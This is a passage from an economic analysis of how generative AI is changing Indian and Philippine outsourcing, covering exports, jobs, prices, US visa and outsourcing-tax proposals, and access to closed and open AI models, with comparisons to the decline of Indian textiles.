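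Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite a field study in which customer-service agents with AI assistance resolved 14% more chats per hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. In an experiment with professional programmers, those using a coding assistant finished a task in less than half the time. A Stanford study of 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies found a smaller average gain of 15 to 20%, because engineers had to fix much of the code that AI wrote. The gain was 35 to 40% for simple tasks in new projects but at most 10% for complex tasks in old systems.

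The customer-service and programming experiments tested tools from 2022 or earlier, and the Stanford study dates from 2025. Today's AI agents can often finish a software task that takes a skilled person a day or more, so the earlier figures probably understate what AI can now do, especially in programming.

Clients don't use all of this ability. Many have old computer systems and poor data, and some are unwilling to pay for automation before they know what it will save. In April 2026 Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, described teams in which AI handles clearly defined, rule-based work under human oversight, according to Business Today (2026). Much of the work clients outsource is of this kind.

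### India's exports and its outsourcing firms

In the fiscal year to March 2026, India's software service exports rose 12.8% to $203.7 billion, while the combined revenue of its ten largest listed IT service companies rose only 3.6% to $93.3 billion. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) compares the two over twenty years. In the table, the firms' 2021 revenue is calculated from the newspaper's figure of 43% growth over the next five years.

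| Fiscal year ending in March | Software service exports, $ billion | Revenue of the ten firms, $ billion | Revenue as a percentage of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 23.6 | 10.7 | 45.5% |
| 2018 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 71.9% |
| 2021 | 100 | about 65 | about 65% |
| 2026 | 203.7 | 93.3 | 45.8% |

The last column only approximates a market share, because the firms' revenue includes sales within India and sales by their foreign subsidiaries. But a narrower measure shows a similar low. In 2026 the ten parent companies alone reported $67.3 billion in foreign-currency revenue, or 33% of exports, the lowest share in at least 21 years.

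Generative AI can't have started this decline. The ratio peaked in 2018 and had fallen about seven percentage points by March 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI could have contributed to the fall after 2022, but the export data do not separate its effect from that of other changes.

One suggested cause is the growth of global capability centres (GCCs). A GCC is an office in a country such as India that a foreign company owns and uses for its own technology and back-office work. If an American bank moves a project from an Indian outsourcing firm to its own office in Bangalore, the work still counts as an Indian export, but the outsourcing firm loses the revenue. G Chokkalingam, an investment researcher quoted by Business Standard, says GCCs have taken market share from the outsourcing firms. The newspaper calls this "one possible explanation".

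Other exporters could also account for part of the gap. The ten firms do not include the hundreds of smaller Indian companies or the Indian offices of foreign outsourcing firms such as Accenture. Without separate figures for each group, it isn't possible to say how much of the shift is due to GCCs.

If GCCs are the main cause, Indian firms may have lost bargaining power while Indian workers gained it. A client that can open its own office will not pay an outsourcing firm much more than that office would cost, which lowers *v* for the firm. The office also gives engineers another possible employer, which raises *c* for them.

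For India as a whole, the move to global capability centres (GCCs) leaves more decisions with foreign companies. A GCC usually bills its parent for its costs plus a modest margin, so most of the profit from a successful product is recorded abroad. But some of the listed Indian firms' profits also leave the country, since foreigners own many of their shares.

### Philippine firms and their owners

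Foreign companies dominated Philippine contact centres long before generative AI. They own most of the firms and tend to buy the successful local ones, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. The Philippines has allowed full foreign ownership since the 1990s and offers tax incentives in special economic zones. Concentrix, an American company, employs about 100,000 people there, and Accenture about 85,000. GCCs are still a small part of the industry, with just over 20,000 jobs by Ammachchi's count.

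Foreign ownership brought investment and training, but it also lets owners abroad take profits out of the country and decide where to place work. AI could increase the share of revenue that leaves the country. If a Manila call centre earns $100 and pays $20 of it to an American software company, the full $100 still counts as exports, but at most $80 is left for Philippine wages, taxes and profits. An industry's exports could therefore grow while the country earns less from them.

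### Employment in the Philippines

Philippine outsourcing employment was still growing in 2025, rising 3.7% to about 1.9 million workers, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). Most of the new jobs, roughly 60,000, were in contact centres and related business services, the part of the industry that seems most exposed to AI. The contact-centre association counts 1.68 million workers in this segment, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

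These totals are good evidence against a collapse by 2025, but they can't show how many more people firms would have hired without AI. Punongbayan also points out that a firm may cut some jobs while adding others.

Revenue per worker was about $21,000 in both 2024 and 2025. It depends on both the number of tasks each person completes and the price of each task, so it can stay flat even if AI has changed the work substantially. For example, if AI lets a worker complete 15% more tasks and clients push the price per task down by 13%, revenue per worker stays almost the same.

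Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that the industry's own survey found two-thirds of firms were actively introducing AI. Only 8% said it had led to job losses, and 13% said it had led to job gains. These are percentages of firms, so a company that lost 5,000 jobs could count the same as one that gained five.

Headcounts may also include people who have no work. Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Ammachchi describes allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees said they had lost their jobs because Verizon, a client, ended its contract. Wipro, an Indian company, put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status, citing poor performance. Neither case shows that AI replaced anyone, but both show how employers can pass the cost of a lost contract or a smaller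 workload on to workers before layoffs appear in the statistics.

### Hiring and entry-level jobs

Job advertisements suggest more trouble than the employment totals do. In the Philippines, postings for BPO and IT jobs in 2024 were less than half their level in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT was released, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. Postings for shop assistants rose over the period.

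Employment kept growing while outsourcing postings fell, partly because many postings are to replace workers who leave. If 400 of a call centre's 1,000 workers leave in a year and it wants to grow by 80, it must hire 480 people. If only 200 leave and it wants to grow by 40, it hires 240, half as many, although its workforce is still growing. The comparison also starts from a single quarter, and technology companies had been hiring unusually fast during the pandemic.

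The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses a more careful design. Its economists had 28 million job listings from 2020 to 2025 and an index of how far each occupation's skills overlap with what generative AI can do. They estimated an equation that can be written as

ln(J) = α + δ + β(E × P) + ε

J is the number of listings for an occupation in a given month. E is the occupation's exposure to AI, and P is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. As in Juhász's equation for French spinning, α allows for permanent differences between occupations and δ for changes common to all of them. A negative β means that listings for more exposed occupations fell relative to the others.

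Job listings for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators, who are much less exposed to AI. For example, if listings for machine operators had risen from 100 to 120, listings for agents would have fallen from 100 to about 91. The group with falling demand also included software developers and accountants.

Listings for exposed jobs that AI tends to support rather than replace, such as teaching and law, followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs. This makes a general slump in office hiring a less likely explanation, but does not rule out a slump in the technology industry, which would hit developers and call centres more than schools. The World Bank also finds that listings dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Employers may have held back because they expected AI to reduce their need for staff,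 or the early drop may have had another cause.

In a related analysis of outsourcing occupations, *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) finds that hiring slowed across South Asia while India's computer service exports surged. Defining these occupations involves some judgement. According to the World Bank's earlier report of the same title (2025), its staff used ChatGPT to propose a list and then substantially revised it by hand. Still, the result shows that strong exports do not guarantee strong hiring.

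New workers seem to be the most affected. Ohnsorge concludes that experienced workers became more productive while entry-level workers had fewer chances of being hired. Nasscom also says that AI affects junior roles in software maintenance. In the United States, a Stanford study of payroll data through June 2026 found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI than in others, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and overall employment. The Straits Times cites both studies. Their findings are compatible because young recruits are a small part of the workforce.

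AI helps new call-centre agents more than experienced ones, but it also takes over the easy calls on which they learn. Some Philippine firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that they expect AI to handle up to half of simple tasks and calls within three years. New agents would then have to start with complaints, financial transactions and problems that involve several computer systems. Only about 15% of applicants get jobs now, and that share could fall.

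### Pay and contract prices

There is less evidence about pay than about hiring. Ohnsorge finds that job listings asking for AI skills offer considerably higher salaries, even compared with listings for the same occupation and place. But employers may ask for AI skills mostly in senior positions, so learning to use AI would not necessarily raise a worker's pay by as much. The listings also don't show what people who already have jobs are paid.

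Freelance websites give some information about prices because clients buy individual pieces of work there. Upwork, one of the largest, reported that earnings per contract rose an average of 11.5% with AI adoption. But demand and pay for simple writing jobs such as proofreading seem to have fallen, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. An average contract value can rise because small, cheap jobs disappear, even if nobody gets paid more for the same task.

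The evidence on large outsourcing contracts is mostly testimony. Crisil, an Indian credit-rating company, said in July 2026 that AI was increasing pressure on prices and leading clients to renegotiate contracts. IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) summarises Crisil's findings but gives no figures for price cuts. Crisil also blames weak spending in the United States and Europe, and a client can cite AI to argue for a discount it wanted anyway.

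Indian firms' profit margins do not show whether the firms have lost bargaining power, because a weaker rupee can offset cuts in their dollar prices. Crisil expected margins to remain at a healthy 22 to 23% in the year to March 2027, partly because the rupee had lost value. The firms earn mostly dollars and pay many of their workers in rupees. If a dollar buys 6% more rupees, a firm can lower its dollar price by more than 5% and still receive the same number of rupees. Exchange rates also affected the previous year's results, when the ten large firms' revenue rose by about 8% in rupees but only 3.6% in dollars.

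Margins can also hold steady while prices fall, if AI reduces costs just as quickly. To measure how much prices have fallen, economists would need to compare the price of the same task, such as handling a billing complaint to the same standard, across successive contracts. The total value of contracts also changes with the amount and difficulty of the work.

AI may also bring in cheaper competitors. Software can now change a call-centre worker's accent during a call. This could help Philippine firms recruit outside Manila, where more applicants are rejected for their accents. It could also let firms in lower-wage countries compete for calls that clients send to the Philippines partly because its workers sound familiar to Americans. That would lower the price of Philippine calls even if people still answered all of them.

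### The case for growth

AI creates work for outsourcing firms as well as replacing it. Companies need people to clean up data, connect AI to old computer systems and check that it works safely. *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026) puts India's revenue from AI services at $10–12 billion. That is equivalent to about 4% of India's technology exports, which were $264.4 billion in the latest fiscal year by Nasscom's broad measure. Some of this AI revenue probably replaces older work for the same clients.

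Cheaper software could also increase demand. Nasscom argues that smaller businesses will be able to afford custom programs and that more companies will find it worthwhile to replace outdated systems. NITI Aayog expects India's technology services to grow by 5 to 7% a year, reaching $500–580 billion by 2035. The council that advised on its report included outsourcing executives and a Nasscom official, so the forecast was not independent of the industry.

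Philippine firms were still expanding in 2026. Ammachchi reports that Concentrix planned a site with 4,000 jobs in Quezon City, and that Omega Healthcare was considering doubling its Philippine workforce from 2,500 to 5,000. Companies usually publicize new sites more than closures, but these plans come from firms that know the technology well.

### The case for decline

Nasscom reports that call centres, software maintenance and routine network management face shrinking markets, that AI is narrowing the advantage of cheap labour, and that some clients are taking work back in-house. An industry association has little reason to exaggerate such problems, so these findings deserve more weight than its growth forecasts.

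Investors also seem worried. The share prices of several large outsourcing companies fell sharply around the time of ChatGPT's release, and those of Concentrix and Teleperformance, which depend heavily on contact centres, had not recovered by 2025. Genpact, which earns more from consulting and data analysis, did better. Bjurman Bergman and Wang read this as a sign that AI could greatly reduce returns from contact centres. But interest rates were also rising, and share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall without job losses.

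Even if AI creates much new work, today's largest exporters may not get it. Rohit Tandon, a consultant at Deloitte, doubts that India's big IT firms can lead the change in their current form and expects newer companies to do so, according to Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026). If those newer companies are Indian, India could keep its exports while its best-known firms decline.

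### How much more work would clients buy?

Whether employment grows depends on how much demand responds to lower prices, as it did when Indian weavers adopted the flying shuttle. Suppose AI doubles each worker's output and competition cuts the price in half. If the elasticity of demand is 0.4, the quantity sold rises by 32% and employment falls by 34%. If it is 1.5, the quantity sold rises by 183% and employment rises by 41%.

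Demand for software is probably more elastic than demand for customer service. Many businesses would buy more software if it were cheaper. A retailer would not have more complaints to answer just because answering them became cheaper, though it might offer phone support at night or to customers who now get only email.

A single country can also grow by taking work from others, but the Philippines has less room to do so than a small exporter because it already employs about 40% of the world's outsourced customer-service workers. Much of any further growth would have to come from work that clients now do themselves, and US proposals to keep call centres in the country could limit that.

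The Philippine industry association, IBPAP, has cut its forecasts. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It now gives two scenarios for that year (*IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, Newsbytes.PH, 2026). The table also includes its 2026 target (*IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*, Ayeng, 2026).

| Year | Revenue, $ billion | Jobs, millions | Revenue per worker |
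|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 1.82 | $20,900 |
| 2025 | 40.3 | 1.89 | $21,300 |
| 2026, target | 42 | 1.97 | $21,300 |
| 2028, slower growth | 43.3 | 1.85 | $23,400 |
| 2028, faster growth | 50.5 | 2.14 | $23,600 |

The lower forecasts are weak evidence of damage from AI. Employment would have had to grow by 9.6% a year from 2025 to reach the original target of 2.5 million, far above the latest growth rate of 3.7%. Punongbayan sees the revision partly as a correction of an overambitious target.

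The two scenarios differ mainly in how much clients buy. In both, revenue per worker rises by 10 or 11% in three years, which ordinary inflation could largely explain. Neither scenario seems to allow for AI that quickly raises output per worker without an equal fall in prices. If revenue per worker rose by 25% instead, the faster scenario's $50.5 billion would support about 1.89 million jobs, the same as in 2025. The slower scenario's $43.3 billion would support only 1.62 million, about 270,000 fewer, even though export revenue would have grown by 7%.

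## Current rules on service trade and access to AI

American clients buy most of the office work that India and the Philippines export, and American companies make the strongest AI models. The US government can therefore tax or restrict what outsourcing firms in those countries sell, and it can also control the AI they need to buy.

### A tax on outsourcing payments

The U.S. Senate's *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), a bill known as the HIRE Act, would charge American businesses a 25% tax on any payment to a foreign person for services that benefit U.S. consumers. Businesses could not deduct the payment or the tax from their taxable income. For a profitable company that pays the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the lost deduction would cost almost as much as the 25% tax, as this example shows.

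| | Today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the foreign supplier | $100 | $100 |
| Outsourcing tax | $0 | $25 |
| Saving on corporate income tax | −$21 | $0 |
| Cost to the client | $79 | $125 |

The client's cost rises by 58%. An American supplier could charge up to $158 for work priced at $100 abroad before the foreign supplier became cheaper. This barrier is lower than Britain's 85% duty on white calicoes in 1813, but still very high for firms that compete on price.

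The tax would also favour AI over foreign workers. In the earlier example, an AI service offers to answer an American retailer's calls for $1.00 each, and the Manila firm cannot accept less than $0.96. If the AI supplier is American, its $1.00 costs the retailer $0.79 after tax. The Manila firm would have to charge $0.63 to match that, which is below its minimum, so it could keep the contract only if the AI service charged more than $1.52. The bill would spend the revenue on retraining and apprenticeships for Americans, but a company that replaced its foreign agents with American software would not pay the tax.

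Moving work to a global capability centre (GCC) would probably not avoid the tax, because an American bank's Indian subsidiary is also a foreign person, and the bill requires the Treasury to write rules against avoidance through related companies. Philippine call centres are more clearly exposed than Indian software firms, because many of their agents talk directly to American shoppers. The bill does not define "consumers", so it is unclear how much of India's software work for banks and factories it would cover.

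Congress has shown little urgency to pass the bill. An attempt to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent failed in 2025, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments*. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed it as in committee in March 2026. If it does not pass, it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) calls it in effect a tariff on services and argues that it would raise technology costs because the United States does not have enough trained workers to take over the work immediately. Even a stalled bill can affect bargaining, since a client can ask its supplier to agree in advance to bear any future tax.

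A separate Senate bill from July 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would deny new federal grants and loans to companies that move call centres abroad. Agents would have to tell callers where they are and offer to transfer them to someone in the United States. Unlike the HIRE Act, this bill also covers AI. Companies would have to tell callers when they were using it and let them ask for a human agent in the United States. The bill lapses on the same date.

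### Visa fees

Indian outsourcing firms do part of their work at clients' offices in the United States, often with staff on H-1B skilled-worker visas. The US government has made these visas, and the permanent residence (green cards) that can follow them, much harder to use. The table draws on Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), ANI's *US H-1B Rule Raises Extension Fees for Firms* (2026) and The Pioneer's *Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro & HCL among IT firms suspended* (2026).

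| Measure | What it does | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential proclamation, September 2025 | Charges $100,000 for most new H-1B workers who come from abroad | A court has barred enforcement since July 2026, but the president has extended it to September 2027 |
| Proposed rule, August 2026 | Charges $103,265 for each petition under the annual H-1B quota | Still a proposal at the end of September |
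| Final rule, August 2026 | Charges $4,000 or $4,500 for each visa extension at firms where most US staff hold H-1B or similar L-1 visas | Effective date of 9 September 2026 |
| Labor Department suspension, October 2026 | Stops eight companies from getting the labour certification that many green cards require | Announced on 8 October 2026 |

The president and his departments can take such steps without Congress, but courts can overturn them. A federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee in June 2026 (Weaver, 2026, *Judge strikes down $100K H1-B visa fee*). The proposed rule would put a similar charge into a regulation and apply it more widely, because the proclamation exempts people who switch to an H-1B visa while already in the United States.

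The costs vary widely. The government expects the charge on extensions to raise an extra $37.9 million in fiscal year 2026, about 0.02% of India's annual software service exports. The proposed fee would add about $17,200 a year for a worker who stayed the usual maximum of six years, and twice that for one who stayed three.

Large outsourcing firms have already cut their registrations for the visa quota by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055, according to the administration. The fee's benefit to American workers is less clear. Legal 500 notes that unemployment among recent graduates fell only from 5.8% to 5.7% between September 2025 and June 2026.

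Some firms can respond by hiring Americans. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) plans to hire 15,000 more people in the United States over five years, according to Hindustan Times' *TCS says will hire 15,000 people in US* (2026). The company expects little effect from the October suspension because its applications for labour certification were in single digits in the previous two years. A small Indian firm with few American staff would find it harder to adapt.

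Clients can also send more work to India. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *US H-1B fee proposal may slow Indian IT hiring, push work offshore*, expects the proposed fee to cause this, and Prokerala's *H-1B fee may drive American jobs abroad* (2026) quotes Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi as saying, "You can either onshore the talent or offshore the work." A visa fee could therefore increase India's exports while hurting the outsourcing firms that relied on sending staff to the US. GCCs, which are already part of the client's company, might gain the most.

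An outsourcing tax would prevent much of this response. If the United States adopted both measures, clients would have stronger reasons to hire locally or use AI. GTRI, an Indian think tank, has told India to prepare for restrictions on outsourcing as well as on visas, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports* (2026).

### Taxing foreign digital services

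India and the Philippines have more freedom to tax foreign AI than they had a year ago. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include software delivered online. They kept renewing this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, until they failed to extend it at a conference in Cameroon. It expired on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

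Accounts of the failure differ. According to The Wire's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference Ends in Deadlock*, the United States, the European Union and Japan wanted a long or permanent extension, which India and other developing countries opposed. The Daily Star's *WTO conference concludes without major agreements* instead names Brazil and the United States as the countries that disagreed. The moratorium remained lapsed in October 2026, when the WTO's General Council met and made no decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

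Sixty-seven WTO members have negotiated a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce that bans these duties among themselves. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, reports that Switzerland is consulting on it until 28 January 2027. India, Pakistan, Brazil and the United States question the agreement's standing in the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States is an awkward ally for India here because it objects to the procedure but wants a permanent ban on the duties.

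Few countries are likely to start charging duties soon. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) points to the practical difficulties, and a customs officer cannot inspect a model's answer as it crosses the border. Governments can more easily apply ordinary taxes to digital services. The Philippines, for example, has charged 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services since June 2025.

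A duty on AI would also protect service exporters much less than a duty on cloth would have protected weavers, who sold nearly all their cloth in India. An American retailer can buy AI at home, where Indian and Philippine taxes do not apply. The duty could even hurt exporters by making their own tools more expensive, as a tax on imported yarn would have hurt weavers. If the Manila firm's AI assistant costs it 3 cents a call, bringing the lowest price it can accept to $0.99, a 40% duty on the assistant would raise that minimum to just over $1.00, and the firm would lose its contract to the rival AI service.

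The power to tax is more useful in bargaining. India is a large market for American technology companies, and it could offer to leave their services untaxed if the United States left Indian services untaxed. In 1934 India made a similar deal with Japan, lowering its duty on Japanese cloth while Japan resumed buying Indian cotton.

India has already given up part of this leverage. It introduced a 6% levy on payments for foreign online advertising in 2016 and a 2% levy on foreign online sales in 2020. The United States objected to both. India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024 and the 6% levy in April 2025, while seeking a trade deal with Washington.

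India's parliament could bring back such a levy, but a promise in a trade agreement is harder to reverse. In its October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies and agreed to support a permanent WTO ban on duties on electronic transmissions. A country that depends on American customers may think such a promise worth making, but it would do better to ask the United States to promise in return not to tax outsourcing payments.

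### Chips and the American export programme

The US Commerce Department decides which advanced AI chips American companies may export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many of these chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, but not India or the Philippines. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. India lost little, but the episode showed that one US department could limit its computing power.

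In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and applications. India can therefore buy AI much sooner after its invention than it could buy spinning machines, which Britain refused to export until 1843. But a firm that rents an American model over the internet loses access to it when the supplier ends the service, whereas a mill owner who had bought a spinning machine could keep using it whatever Britain did.

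The administration has been open about wanting a dominant position. In January 2026 the president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which describes the administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". The title refers to the period when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world, and the paper examines whether AI will cause a second divergence.

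The paper gives no firm answer. It collects estimates of how much AI could raise GDP, mostly for the United States or the world, ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. One study, by Alonso and colleagues, puts the long-run gain for the United States at 4.7 to 19.5%. The high figure assumes that AI mainly replaces unskilled labour, which would widen the gap between countries. That assumption does not fit Indian programmers or Philippine call-centre agents very well, since they are fairly skilled by local standards.

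The Council of Economic Advisers also promotes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. It reports that members' economies grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1% for the G7 group of large rich economies. The United States launched the partnership in December 2025, after the period these figures cover, so they are not evidence that joining helps.

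The paper is better evidence of American intentions than of AI's effects. A government that wants the world to use its technology has a reason to keep selling it, which makes a sudden cut-off less likely. But the more Indian and Philippine firms rely on American AI, the more the United States could extract from them by threatening to cut it off.

### Restricted and open models

AI companies also decide who can use their best models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. An outsourcing firm without access would have been at a disadvantage competing for security work against a rival that had it.

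The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A delay that short would rarely cause an exporter to lose a multi-year contract. Longer delays, or restrictions by nationality, could do much more damage.

Open-weight models offer some protection. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Nobody can take back a copy that a firm has downloaded. The best of these models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are Chinese. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

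Ergo is weaker than the best closed models but much cheaper. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Which model is the better buy depends on what it costs to have a person redo the failed tasks. If Opus costs $1 a task, Ergo costs $0.10. With *F* as the cost of redoing a task, Ergo is cheaper when

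0.10 + 0.35*F* < 1.00 + 0.15*F*, and therefore *F* < 4.50

An American company that pays an engineer $20 to redo a task would choose Opus, while an Indian firm that pays $4 would slightly prefer Ergo. Low wages therefore make it easier for exporters to work with weaker models, provided their engineers notice the mistakes.

Open models improve an exporter's bargaining position with AI companies by giving it another supplier. They do not help it much with its clients, who can download the same models and stop outsourcing. Some American clients may also refuse to let an exporter use open Chinese models on their data.

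### India's own computing power

India needs chips to run open models or train its own. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme of about 10,400 crore rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion. It subsidises computing time for companies and researchers and supports the development of Indian models. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bangalore company, to build a large language model with this help.

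The programme makes Indian firms less dependent on foreign AI companies, but it still relies on foreign chips. Its budget is also small compared with private AI investment in the United States, which the Council of Economic Advisers puts at more than $470 billion between 2013 and 2024. India is unlikely to match the best American models on the programme's budget, but it could maintain the skills needed to adapt open models to Indian languages and to clients' old software.

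India is also trying to attract foreign data centres. A 2026 law gives a tax exemption to foreign companies that buy services from approved data centres in India. In August the government asked Parliament to simplify the scheme so that each company and data centre would no longer need its own official notification. Nasscom supported the change and opposed tying the exemption to unrelated investment or sourcing conditions, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

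Such conditions are one of the few ways India could use the exemption to gain bargaining power. It could, for example, ask a foreign company to reserve some computing time for Indian firms at a fixed price. Companies might then build elsewhere, which is Nasscom's concern. But without conditions, India would have little say over who can use the data centres on its territory, since a foreign owner can refuse Indian customers as easily as customers in other countries.

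## Which causes of the textile decline could recur

Machines, foreign duties and the East India Company's power all reduced what Indian textile workers could earn. Only some of the conditions behind them still exist. The table lists six possible causes, the condition behind each in the textile trade, and the evidence that would show the same condition in outsourced office work today.

| Cause | Condition in the textile trade | Evidence to look for now |
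|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machine output | Mill yarn and cloth limited what buyers would pay for handmade goods | The price of the same task falls, most of all where AI can do it alone |
| Work that machines do badly | Power looms were slow at coloured and patterned cloth | Prices and hiring hold up for difficult tasks even as AI improves |
| Inelastic demand | Indians probably bought little more cloth when the flying shuttle made it cheaper | Orders grow more slowly than output per worker |
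| Few buyers or few technology suppliers | The Company bound weavers with advances, and Britain banned exports of spinning machinery until 1843 | Exporters accept prices that other clients would beat, or AI fees take a growing share of their revenue |
| Closed foreign markets | British duties on white calicoes reached 85% | Clients replace foreign suppliers with more expensive American ones |
| Lost freedom to make policy | London set India's tariffs | A government drops a policy it wanted because a foreign power objects |

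### A ceiling on prices

AI already seems to limit what clients will pay. The bank Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce Indian IT service companies' revenue by 3 to 4% in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). This figure averages over all their work, so prices must be falling faster for the tasks AI does best. For comparison, London prices for Indian cloth fell by about 2.7% a year between 1785 and 1810.

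One year's forecast is not enough to establish a trend, and Nomura thinks the effect could start to ease within two or three quarters. The Indian brokerage Systematix expects more pressure on the prices of traditional services, even as demand for new AI projects grows, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) describes some clients demanding steep price cuts.

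Low wages offer some protection, but perhaps not for long. According to "AI could keep poor countries poor", an essay from Under Development, the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 10 to 50 each year. Suppose a task costs $5 in wages and $20 with AI. Even at the slower rate, AI becomes cheaper after about seven months, and after a year it costs $2, which is less than the worker would cost at half pay. However, people often have to check the AI's work, and the cost of checking falls more slowly.

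Employment totals can hide this pressure. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the number of British handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, although their weekly earnings more than halved. Almost anyone could take up a handloom, so the pressure showed in pay. Outsourcing firms choose how many people to employ, so the pressure there is more likely to show in hiring. India's top IT firms hired about 600,000 graduates in fiscal year 2022 and only 120,000 in 2025, according to Under Development, though the earlier year was part of a hiring boom. Freelance translation is easier to enter, and its pay fell, as in handloom weaving. Translators' hourly rates posted on Upwork dropped by more than 20% after ChatGPT's release.

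### Work that machines do badly

Indian handloom weavers kept the market for saris and other patterned cloth, and outsourcing firms hope to find a similar niche. Punit (2026) reports in *Indian IT industry wants to take on ‘unglamorous’ AI work* that they want to help American companies put AI to use. In *To trade coders for Legos, India needs a better deal*, a column on ThePrint, Andy Mukherjee of Bloomberg Opinion gives an example of the more difficult work: many programmers can write a script that processes a refund, but few can build the controls that decide whether an AI agent may give an angry customer a $50 voucher.

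Cheap AI could increase demand for this work, as cheap yarn increased demand for weaving. Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and more than twice as many by 1820. But their best-paid years ended around 1800, and most of the work later moved to power looms.

AI's weaknesses change much faster than the power loom's did. A firm that specialises in correcting the errors of this year's models may have to find another speciality when the next models are released.

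The evidence so far is mixed. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) reports that large contracts are holding up the total value of Indian IT firms' new business, while AI-related price pressure and cautious spending squeeze smaller projects. This could mean that AI handles big, complicated jobs badly, or that clients are combining small jobs into large contracts to get a discount.

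### More work, fewer recruits

Cheaper work need not mean fewer jobs if clients order enough of it. The brokerage CLSA thinks that by fiscal year 2030 the extra work AI brings could more than make up for the revenue Indian IT firms lose to automation, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

A recovery in revenue would not necessarily bring back the jobs. Under Development reports that India's technology revenue is growing by 6% a year and its workforce by 2%, and Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* also describes a weakening link between exports and hiring. Demand is therefore still growing fast enough to avoid a net loss of jobs. It is unknown whether demand will keep up as AI improves. A proper test would need the number of tasks that clients buy, which nobody publishes.

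### Few buyers, few suppliers

Neither country's exporters face a buyer like the East India Company. American clients cannot jail a supplier or post guards over its programmers, and many of them compete for the same engineers through their own offices in India. But a small firm with one big client is still in a weak position, and workers would be too if employers agreed not to hire each other's staff. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, British factory owners did this in practice.

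The market for AI is more concentrated. A few American companies sell the strongest models, but the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly and exporters can switch to open models. There is little sign yet that AI companies are using their position to overcharge.

A bigger problem for exporters is that their clients can buy the same technology. Unlike a family in Calcutta, which had no use for a power loom, a bank in New York can use the same AI model as its Indian supplier. Mint's *Factories to the fore* points out that AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can write code and process claims, which is much of what Indian firms sell.

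### Foreign markets and self-government

The proposed American tax on outsourcing payments has not passed, so for now closed markets are mainly a threat clients can use in negotiations.

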